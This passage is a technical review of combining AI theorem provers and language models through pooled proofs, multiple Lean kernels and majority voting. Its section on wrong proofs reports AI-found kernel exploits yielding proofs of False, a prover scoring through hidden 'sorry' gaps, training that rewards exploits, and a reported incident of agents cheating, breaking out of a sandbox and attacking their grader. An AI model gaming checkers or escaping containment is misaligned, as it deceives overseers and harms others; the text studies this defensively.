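The comparison does not fully separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computing. Trying all suggestions took 2.3 times as many steps per proof as pooling, and the researchers could not give a single model an equally wide search because it would have run for more than a week. Doubling the number of tactics each model could try at a step raised the average for a single model from 74.2 theorems to 96.6 on the sample of 500, almost as many as the 98.8 that pairs of models averaged by pooling. Much of what a second model adds can therefore come from a broader search with the first, although this may take more computing.

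### Tests with a fixed number of attempts

Recent provers often write a whole proof at once, which makes it easier to hold the budget fixed. Nicholas Jiang (not Albert Jiang of Thor) and colleagues held it fixed in a 2025 manuscript that combined three provers of 7 billion parameters each: Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-SFT and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Each prover alone had 24 attempts at every MiniF2F test problem, and the combination also had 24, eight from each prover.

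The best single prover, Goedel-Prover-SFT, solved 87 of the 244 problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 83 and Kimina-Prover 72. The combination solved 94.6 on average, 8.7% more than the best single prover. To get this average, the researchers drew eight of each prover's 24 recorded attempts at random and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The combination beat the best single prover in every draw. But all the draws reused the same recorded attempts, so they do not show how much the result would change with new attempts or other problems.

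The manuscript has not been peer reviewed, and its scores for single provers are unusually low. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) also reports MiniF2F scores for two of the three provers. With 32 attempts, eight more than in the manuscript, Goedel-Prover-SFT scored 56.5% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 64.6%. The manuscript's figures amount to 36% and 34%, and the eight extra attempts are unlikely to explain such a difference. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is also clearly ahead in the later measurements, so giving two-thirds of its attempts to the other provers would lose more proofs than it did in the manuscript.

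Olejniczak and colleagues instead gave a single prover several equivalent versions of the same statement. Changes that leave the mathematics intact, such as reordering terms, can strongly affect a prover's success. In several cases, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed to prove the original statement in 64 attempts but proved a rewritten version at least half the time.

The method starts with the original statement and adds seven versions of it, produced mainly with rewriting rules from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Each of the eight gets an equal share of the attempts. If the prover proves a rewritten version, the system puts the rewriting steps before that proof, and Lean checks the result as a proof of the original statement.

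The gains were uneven. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 66.8% to 67.6% on MiniF2F. On a set of inequalities that other researchers had transformed to test robustness, the model's score rose from 37.3% to 45.5%, but on the untransformed inequalities it fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. Two versions of Goedel-Prover also did slightly worse on MiniF2F with the method, falling from 57.8% to 57.6% and from 59.0% to 57.1%.

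Olejniczak and colleagues prove that spreading attempts over more versions of a statement never lowers the expected success rate if every version's rate comes from the same distribution. Their measurements suggest that this assumption often fails, since all three provers did worse on random rewritings of the MiniF2F statements than on the originals. An attempt on a less familiar version then takes the place of one on a version that suits the prover better. The transformed inequalities are already awkwardly stated, so rewriting can help more with them.

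### Pairing a specialist with a generalist

Proofs in real Lean projects often depend on definitions and lemmas specific to the project. General language models are better at using this context, while models trained on Lean proofs make fewer errors in Lean's syntax and tactics. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) paired a general model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a Lean specialist, DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

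The system first tries a few automatic tactics, then runs the generalist to generate a proof and, if that fails, the specialist. If both proofs fail, GPT-5-mini compares them along with Lean's error messages and picks the more promising one to repair. After each repair, it compares the new version with the best so far. If several repairs in a row bring no improvement, the system generates new proofs with both the generalist and the specialist.

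GPT-5-mini is an imperfect checker in this procedure, since it may misjudge which failed proof is closer to success. Such a mistake can waste effort but cannot make Lean accept a wrong proof. The judgements helped somewhat, as replacing them with random choices lowered the share of theorems proved from 59.28% to 57.16% and slightly raised the cost.

Without the automatic tactics, the system proved 60.71% of the theorems across seven Lean projects, with an average of 20.71 model calls. With 32 attempts each, GPT-5-mini alone proved 49.75% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alone proved 51.71%.

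The pairing accounts for only part of this gain, because the single models had no chance to repair failed proofs. In the full system, 28% of the successful proofs came from automatic tactics, 30% from the generalist's first attempt, 9% from the specialist's first attempt and 30% from repairs. The specialist's share is low partly because it was given only the theorems the generalist had failed to prove. Pooling without repair also beat either model alone, but stopped improving sooner. On Carleson, one of the seven projects, it levelled off at 50%, compared with 40% and 46% for the two models separately.

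### When one prover is much stronger

One better prover can prove more theorems than many similar ones combined. In *QEDCartographer*, Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024) developed a prover that estimates how much work remains after each tactic and follows the most promising path. They report that it proved 21.4% of about 12,000 CoqGym theorems, compared with 19.8% for an earlier single prover, Proverbot9001, and 19.2% for Diva's 62 models together. Diva proved a higher share in its own experiment, but First and Brun had excluded one project that caused errors in Coq. The small gap between Proverbot9001 and Diva may therefore partly reflect the choice of theorems.

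Kaufman and colleagues found a similar limit with weak models. Two of their models proved 53 and 42 of the 500 sampled theorems. Together they proved 69 when their results were pooled and 90 when they cooperated, still fewer than the 97 proved by the best single model. Two stronger models, which proved 97 and 89 individually, reached 111 with pooling and 126 with cooperation. Cooperation added about 30% to the pooled result for the weak pair and 13% for the strong pair.

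A weaker prover can still help a stronger one if it works differently. CoqHammer alone proves 26.6% of the CoqGym theorems, more than QEDCartographer, but Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report that the two together prove 31.8%. Adding similar models helps less. When Kaufman and colleagues expanded their pool from five models to 11, the total rose from 3,287 theorems to 3,586, even though the new models were good on average. The original five proved more than that when they cooperated.

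These experiments do not show how much the strongest current provers would gain from weaker partners. According to the manuscript by Nicholas Jiang and his co-authors, the best provers had solved more than 95% of the MiniF2F test problems by late 2025, so any combination could gain less than five percentage points there. They propose repeating their experiment with models of up to 671 billion parameters and with harder problems, but report no results. Some leading systems combine several searches. Kaufman and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry2, a geometry prover whose searches record proven facts in a shared database.

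### The Equational Theories Project

A proof assistant can also combine the work of people and programs that have little else in common. The mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to test this kind of collaboration. The project concerned *magmas*, which are sets with a single operation that combines two elements into one. The operation need not obey any familiar rule, such as x·y = y·x.

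The participants listed 4,694 possible laws for such an operation and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first law implies the second. A positive answer requires a proof, and a negative one requires a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. Participants formalised the answers in Lean, which checked contributions from both people and programs.

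Different contributors suited different questions. Computer searches through small finite magmas settled most of the negative cases. Automated theorem provers such as Vampire found many of the positive proofs, which participants converted into Lean. People devised new constructions, including infinite magmas, for the cases these methods did not settle. Language models played a minor role, mainly helping participants write code.

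The contributions also built on one another. If one person proves that law A implies law B, and a program proves that B implies C, no one needs to prove separately that A implies C. The participants therefore needed direct proofs for only a small fraction of the true implications.

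## Can a proof assistant accept a wrong proof?

It can. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checking program both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory. Such faults are rare, but the union rule returns whatever the checker accepts, so its guarantee holds only if the checker is correct.

A wrong proof can get through in three places. The kernel may have a bug. The software around the kernel, such as the compiler or the code that manages memory, may fail. The evaluation script, which runs the proof assistant on a batch of proofs and counts the successes, may count a failure as a success. A formal statement that doesn't express the intended theorem is a separate problem, since the proof of that statement is still valid.

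### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A kernel is sound if it accepts no wrong proofs. One accepted wrong proof shows that a kernel is unsound, but because there are infinitely many possible wrong proofs, no number of correct verdicts can show that it is sound. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, contrast this with the claim that a theorem has a proof, which a single proof is enough to establish. They compare soundness to computer security, where one successful attack reveals a weakness but a long run of failed attacks does not rule one out.

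Kang and Kim list three ways to reduce the doubt: recheck proofs with an independent program, prove the kernel itself correct, or keep it small enough for people to inspect. Work on proving Lean's kernel correct has begun. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of the kernel written in Lean, with a proof that parts of it are correct. This work had already exposed one soundness bug, which was then fixed.

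Even a complete proof that a kernel implements its logical theory correctly would assume that the theory contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof of its consistency must come from a stronger theory. The faults found in Lean in 2026 were ordinary software bugs.

### Checking proofs from an untrusted source

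Lean lets users write programs that extend Lean, for example by adding notation or automating parts of a proof, and it runs these programs while it processes a file. This helps mathematicians, but it is risky when the file comes from a stranger. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two specialists, points out that such a program can write to the computer's disk or change what the command for stating a theorem does.

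Rute (2025) outlined a safer procedure on the Lean community's forum. One party writes the theorem's statement, and an untrusted prover supplies the proof. A separate program then checks that the submitted theorem has exactly the original statement. A tool called *comparator* now works this way. It processes the submission in an isolated environment and exports the definitions and proofs to a data file. The file cannot run code, so a deception can only work if it survives in the exported proof.

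### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. The program could therefore make the kernel accept any statement. But it had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect users of comparator.

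The next bug did affect them. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that contained a supposed disproof of the conjecture. One of the specialists behind the post on soundness bugs writes that Kumar used it as a tongue-in-cheek part of his company's launch, and that anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see the cheat.

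Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote a post-mortem, and skybrian posted long extracts from it on a discussion site in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to these extracts, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. The kernel had omitted a check on certain complicated type definitions. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, makes this check, so only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could reach the bug.

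More fixes followed in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, which included 12 changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. According to Lean's notes, five of them, including the two July fixes, repaired soundness faults, and a sixth repaired a possible one. Two of the five faults, the Collatz bug and one other, could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an independent kernel.

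Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which he had found using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one in Lean's memory management. An OpenAI agent used one of the kernel bugs to produce two distinct false proofs. Lean's developers released fixes for all three bugs on 21 August. According to Lean's notes for the September version, all three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter for anyone checking proofs from an untrusted source, but not for projects that check only their own code.

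### Faults outside the kernel

A kernel with no mistakes in its own code still depends on other software. Lean uses the GMP library to calculate with very large numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can cause Lean to compute wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until the August update.

A fault in Lean's compiled code produced a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. In an extreme case, the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different result from the function's logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed the associated memory error about three hours after the company reported the fault, and fixed the mismatch within five days.

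The kernel worked correctly. It checks whether a theorem follows from its *axioms*, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. Users can also tell Lean to accept the result of compiled code, which adds another axiom, and the false proof relied on an axiom of this kind. Lean lists a theorem's axioms on request, so anyone who looked at the list would have seen the extra one.

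Evaluation scripts can overlook such warnings. A common script compiles each proof and searches its text for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had earlier benefited from a fault in Lean's interface that could hide these gaps. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) audited the model's proofs on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, and the number solved with 128 attempts per problem fell from 18 to 10.

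The uncorrected scores also exaggerated the value of more attempts. Going from 32 to 128 attempts appeared to raise the number of solved problems from 13 to 18, but the number of genuine solutions rose only from 9 to 10. For a method that guided the attempts with tree search, the audit reduced the score at 128 attempts from 44 to 25.

Vamshi and Yang audited every accepted proof by having Lean list the axioms it depended on. They removed any proof that relied on the axiom that Lean uses in place of a missing argument, and found no such proofs from the two other provers they tested. The audit does not rule out every kind of cheating. Rute cautions that the axiom-listing command is part of Lean's interface and may have bugs, which is a reason to export proofs and check them separately.

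### Requiring several kernels to agree

Several programmers have written their own versions of Lean's kernel. Lean's slides from June 2026 list nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, the program described in *Lean4Lean*. A cautious user can require several kernels to accept a proof before trusting it.

This rule combines checkers by intersection, just as the union rule combines generators by union. Let A(c) be the set of proofs that checker c accepts. Checkers c₁ to cₙ together accept

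A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ).

A wrong proof gets through only if every checker accepts it, so adding a checker may block more wrong proofs but can't let in any that the others rejected. The union rule misses a theorem only if every generator fails to prove it. A system can use both rules by collecting proofs from many generators and returning only those that every checker accepts.

An extra checker can still do harm by rejecting correct proofs. It also adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the others. If two kernels each accept one in a thousand wrong proofs, and their errors are independent, one in a million wrong proofs will pass both. If they accept the same wrong proofs, the rate stays at one in a thousand.

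Lean's release notes and the post-mortem show how independent kernels fared against four of the faults.

| Fault in the official checker | Independent kernels without the fault | Independent kernels that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on type definitions (the Collatz bug) | nanoda | lean4lean |
| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier queries | nanoda | None named |
| Missing check on what counts as a proposition | lean4lean, as far as Lean's developers know | nanoda |
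| Memory management | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime software, such as nanoda | None named |

Neither nanoda nor lean4lean would have been enough alone. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for these definitions was ported from the official code. Nanoda's code was independent and did not have that bug, but a week-old version of nanoda still accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's notes on the July fix therefore advise users who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

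Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find the bug had recently become available. In either case, using two checkers with unrelated bugs offers less protection than the rarity of each bug suggests, because someone can search for a single file that exploits both.

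The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests how often such programs make the same mistakes. One round compared November 2026 versions of 36 checkers, including some written in COBOL and TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean rejected all the invalid proofs. Nine other checkers accepted at least one, and six of them accepted the same one. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which would have been lost if a proof had to pass lean4lean to count as valid. The official kernel's perfect score is limited evidence of soundness, because the tests can cover only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

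### How much does a rare fault matter?

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz file, notes that soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In December 2025, Rute said that AI proofs exploiting quirks of Lean had so far been rare. The faults found in 2026 became public, and the developers fixed the most serious ones quickly.

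Rechecking old proofs is also easy. After a repair, anyone can run the new kernel on everything the old one accepted, whereas a journal that found one of its referees careless would need people to reread the papers. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest independent checker takes about one minute.

Although these bugs matter only for untrusted proofs, a system that pools the outputs of several models relies entirely on such proofs. The false acceptance rate also depends on the source of the wrong proofs. Accidental errors almost never trigger a kernel bug. But if developers train a model to produce proofs that the kernel accepts, the model gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving the theorem. Once it finds an exploit, further training makes the exploit more common.

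A proof of False can also be reused, since it yields a proof of any theorem. If one generator in a pool had such an exploit, the pool would appear to solve every task. The danger is greatest for unsolved problems, because if no generator can find a genuine proof, every accepted proof is wrong, however low the false acceptance rate is.

There is already evidence that AI agents attack the program that grades them. Kang and Kim describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on security tasks in an isolated test environment, broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By their account, most of the agents had already cheated on their tasks, and they attacked the grader before anything else.

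Specialists disagree about whether an exploit in Lean could go unnoticed. Max and Thomas, who wrote the post on soundness bugs, have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result passes comparator and experienced Lean programmers don't find its flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be an exploit or a subtly wrong formal statement.

Max expects this because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving, and such training regularly produces models that cheat. According to Lean's notes, OpenAI's discoveries came from adversarial testing, but Max is unsure whether the models found all of the bugs in a deliberate search or found some of them while cheating during training.

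Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks people would notice. Bypassing Lean's normal checks usually takes distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. Reviewers can also load a suspicious proof from its exported data file without running the attacker's code, and examine it in many ways. In the Collatz case, writing the faulty definition as ordinary source code produces an error.

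Thomas worries more about exploits hidden in very large proofs. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, far more than any reviewer could read.

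## What happens when the answer is chosen by vote?

Many tasks have no proof assistant or other reliable checker. A common substitute is a plurality vote. Voting often beats taking a single sample, but as samples are added, its accuracy can level off far below coverage.

### How a vote works

Researchers call voting over samples of one model *self-consistency*. The system runs the model several times on the same problem, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, then takes a vote over only the final answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an early example in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting over several models works the same way, except that each model contributes its own answers.

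The system must decide when two answers are equal. For mathematics, software can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but differences in wording can still cause errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes a chemistry problem where four models agreed on "pH 4.26 at 25% and 8.52 at equivalence". The grading software marked this wrong because the answer key had only "4.26; 8.52".

Liu counted two programs as equal if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, programs passed further tests 95.2% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 52.9% of the time when it split.

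### The modal ceiling

Bay and Yearick use the law of large numbers to derive the limit of a vote. For a given task, let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a. As the number of samples grows, the share of samples with answer a approaches p(a). If one answer, called the mode, is more probable than every other, it eventually gets the most votes.

With unlimited samples, the vote is therefore right on exactly the tasks where the mode is correct. As the number of samples grows, its accuracy approaches the share of such tasks, which Bay and Yearick call the *modal ceiling*. This ceiling does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more cannot raise it.

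If the correct answer is possible but is not the most probable answer, taking more samples makes it more likely to appear but eventually less likely to win the vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the same result by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. If the wrong answer is more probable, the chance that the vote is correct falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

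The table compares two tasks on which the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3. On task 1, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4, and its other wrong answers vary so much that none appears twice. On task 2, it gives each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. Ties are broken at random.

| Samples | A correct answer is among them | Vote is correct on task 1 | Vote is correct on task 2 |
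|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 57% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% | more than 99% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% | almost 100% |

On task 1, a vote over ten samples is slightly more accurate than a single sample because it filters out one-off answers. With more samples, the common wrong answer gets clearly more votes than any other. An experiment with few samples can therefore show that voting helps on a task where it would fail with more. Task 1 is a counterexample to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always improves with more samples.

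On task 2, the model is usually wrong, but its wrong answers are so varied that the correct one still gets the most votes. The same thing happened in one of Bay and Yearick's datasets, where the modal ceiling was 45% but the model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

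Bay and Yearick suggest sampling until the number of samples is similar to the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², which is small when a few answers dominate. This rule can stop sampling too early. On task 1, the effective number is only 4, but 100 samples do not settle the vote. The gap between the two leading answers matters more. If their probabilities add up to q and differ by d, the expected lead after n samples is dn, while random variation in the lead is at most about √(qn). The leader is clear only when n is well above q/d², which is 70 on task 1.

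Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, describe a system that samples answers until there is strong statistical evidence that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often over unlimited samples. On MATH-500, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten matched a fixed 100. The method reduces the number of samples needed for a vote but does not raise the maximum accuracy voting can reach.

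### How far the vote falls short of coverage

The best-known evidence of this limit is a 2024 experiment by Brown and colleagues with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage far more than selection accuracy. They tried selecting answers by plurality vote, by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores, and by taking the sample the reward model scored highest. Accuracy levelled off at around 100 samples with all three methods. Later samples sometimes included the first correct answer to a hard problem, but a few correct answers among thousands do not change which answer is most common.

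Bay and Yearick reanalysed these samples for GSM8K, the easier set, where the same model answered correctly 77% of the time. Voting raised this to 87%, and coverage was about 100%. They found a larger gap between voting and coverage in another public dataset, which has 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88%.

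Those are small models from 2024. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B) on 150 competition problems. With 16 samples per problem, the vote was correct 78.4% of the time on average, and the samples included a correct answer 87.7% of the time. The gap was nine percentage points, compared with 43 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the difference may come from the smaller number of samples, since more samples would include a correct answer more often. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer only 43% of the time, so even perfect selection would have left most of the errors.

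Komiyama and colleagues estimated the modal ceiling directly from at least 80 samples per problem. On the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, their estimates were 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a small model from Nvidia.

Voting does worse on hard science questions, at least with small models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested one Qwen model and one Llama model on the 198 graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting hurt Qwen on 56.6% of the questions and Llama, whose accuracy was close to chance, on 65.7%. Greater agreement among the samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

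Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. For example, it might lower the chance of success from 0.2 to zero on six questions and raise it from 0.6 to one on four. Voting would then lose 1.2 expected correct answers on the six questions and gain 1.6 on the other four.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Much of the confidence in voting goes back to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It concerns an odd number M of voters who each make a yes-or-no decision, independently of one another, and are each right with probability p. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses a vote to classify speakers at council meetings, gives the probability that the majority is right as

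Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(M − k),

where the sum runs over every k greater than M/2. If p is above one half, this probability approaches one as M grows. With p = 0.6, it is 65% for three voters, 75% for 11 and 98% for 101. If p is below one half, it approaches zero.

Repeated samples from one model are independent on any given task, but the model's chance of answering correctly, p, varies between tasks. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that the accuracy of a majority vote over unlimited samples is the share of tasks with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half. If a model is right 90% of the time on half its yes-or-no tasks and 30% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is 60%, but the vote is right on only 50% of the tasks. If the model is instead right 55% of the time on 90% of the tasks and never right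 on the rest, its average accuracy is 49.5%, but the vote is right on 90% of the tasks. Average accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether voting will help.

When different models vote, the main difficulty is that they tend to fail on the same tasks. The council-meeting study combined three classifiers that used the same underlying model and had accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, at least two would have been right 94.3% of the time. The actual vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best classifier.

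*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how much error remains in an unlimited panel of equally accurate models. It assumes that a model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and that any two models' scores have correlation ρ. If each model has accuracy α, the panel's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A panel of models that are each 80% accurate would have an error rate of 0.4% at ρ = 0.1 and 11.7% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 all the models make the same errors, so the rate is 20%, the same as for one model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also derives a limit of this kind, using a model calibrated on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks.

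When there are more than two possible answers, the result of a vote also depends on whether the models that fail choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice legal questions, an average of 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although lucky guesses probably inflate that figure.

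### Voting across different models

If models make different mistakes, a vote over their combined samples can pick the correct answer even when a vote over each model's own samples does not. Suppose model A gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a wrong answer, x, with probability 0.5. Model B also gives the correct answer with probability 0.4, but gives a different wrong answer, y, with probability 0.5. With enough samples, voting over A alone returns x, and voting over B alone returns y. If half the samples come from each model, the correct answer still has probability 0.4, but x and y have only 0.25 each, so the correct answer wins. If both models give x most often, mixing them does not help.

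Liu tested this idea on seven benchmarks. Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidates for each problem. Each model in a panel of four (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system returned the candidate whose answer matched the most panel answers.

The panel was more accurate than a vote over the 12 candidates on all seven benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, it raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, from 65.4% to 72.6%. The gain was 0.5 points on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the candidates instead, the panel's gain on OlympiadBench was 4.8 points.

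Liu also compared the panel with four models trained to score solutions. Two were process reward models, which score each step. One was an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution, and one wrote out an assessment before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each method returned a correct answer from the same 12 candidates.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
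|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over the 12 candidates | 95.2 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Process reward model, 7B | 92.8 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Process reward model, 72B | 94.6 | 32.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6 | 30.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| Written assessment, 14B | 93.6 | 26.8 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Four-model panel | 96.6 | 35.9 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Perfect selection | 98.6 | 53.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

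The panel came first or tied for first among the real methods in every column, but some of its leads could be due to chance. On MATH-500, it clearly beat three of the scorers, but its one-point lead over the outcome reward model was not statistically significant. Its lead over the larger process reward model on GPQA Diamond was also not significant. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the panel's lead on AIME 2025 is one problem. The four scorers specialised in mathematics, and all of them did worse than the simple vote on the science questions.

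The panel had an advantage over the simple vote because it used four extra answers, three of them from other models. More samples from Qwen did not close the gap. On AIME 2024, a vote over 32 Qwen samples scored 43.3%, while the panel's vote, with one answer per model, scored 70.0%. The panel could exceed the 56.7% for perfect selection because it was not limited to Qwen's candidates.

Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models in the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different families. To separate this effect from differences in accuracy, Liu compared votes over different models with votes over repeated samples of the same models. Mixing the models added 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, the effect ranged from a loss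 of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

### When the whole panel agrees

Agreement can show which answers deserve more trust. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. The system could return these answers and pass the remaining problems to a person. Unanimous answers were correct less often on GPQA Diamond (76.9%) and on MMLU-Pro (70.2%), a test of broad knowledge with ten options per question.

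Liu gives a formula for the chance that all M models agree on the same wrong answer:

sᴹ × E[(1 − q)ᴹ].

Here q is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E is the average over problems, and s is the chance that a wrong model makes the shared mistake. Four models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would all be wrong on 0.16% of problems. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and q follows a Beta distribution as Liu assumes, they would all be wrong on 7% of problems. With s = 0.9, they would all make the shared mistake on 4.6% of problems.

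The measured rate was close to zero in competition mathematics, 3.0% on GPQA Diamond and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave the energy per mole, but the answer key required it per gram. Voting cannot detect an error that all the models share, and adding another model that makes the same error does not help.

### Is a vote better than the best model?

Adding a model can make a vote less accurate, which cannot happen under the union rule. When Liu removed either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70% to 77%. It rose more, to 90%, when the stronger models Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability, but notes that users often do not know in advance which member is strongest.

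Weighting the votes can limit the damage from weaker models. Komiyama and colleagues calculated the weights that would maximise the accuracy of a vote over an unlimited number of answers. On AIME 2025, their weighted mixture scored 93.3% and the best single model 90.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. They appear to have fitted the weights to those same problems. In a fairer test, which applied weights fitted on the 2024 problems to the 2025 problems, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

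Ma and Zhang compared mixed systems with the stronger model alone. Their system started with a vote over 16 samples from one model. It changed the answer only if enough of eight samples from a second model agreed on a different one. With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as the first model and Qwen3-30B as the second, requiring five of the eight to agree raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B samples alone was correct 84.0% of the time. Combining Qwen3-30B with GPT-OSS-20B, the next-best model, gave no clear improvement over Qwen3-30B alone.

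Ma and Zhang had more success when they asked each model to write programs that computed the answer. If at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, the system returned that answer instead. This raised average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. But the programs changed the answer in only 3.9% of cases, and a program can run successfully and still solve the wrong problem.

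## What happens when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers?

A test suite or reward model judges each candidate separately, so it can pick out a correct answer that only one candidate in a hundred gives, which a vote would usually miss. But each extra candidate is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore levels off at the checker's precision, and with some selection methods it eventually falls.

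### The precision ceiling

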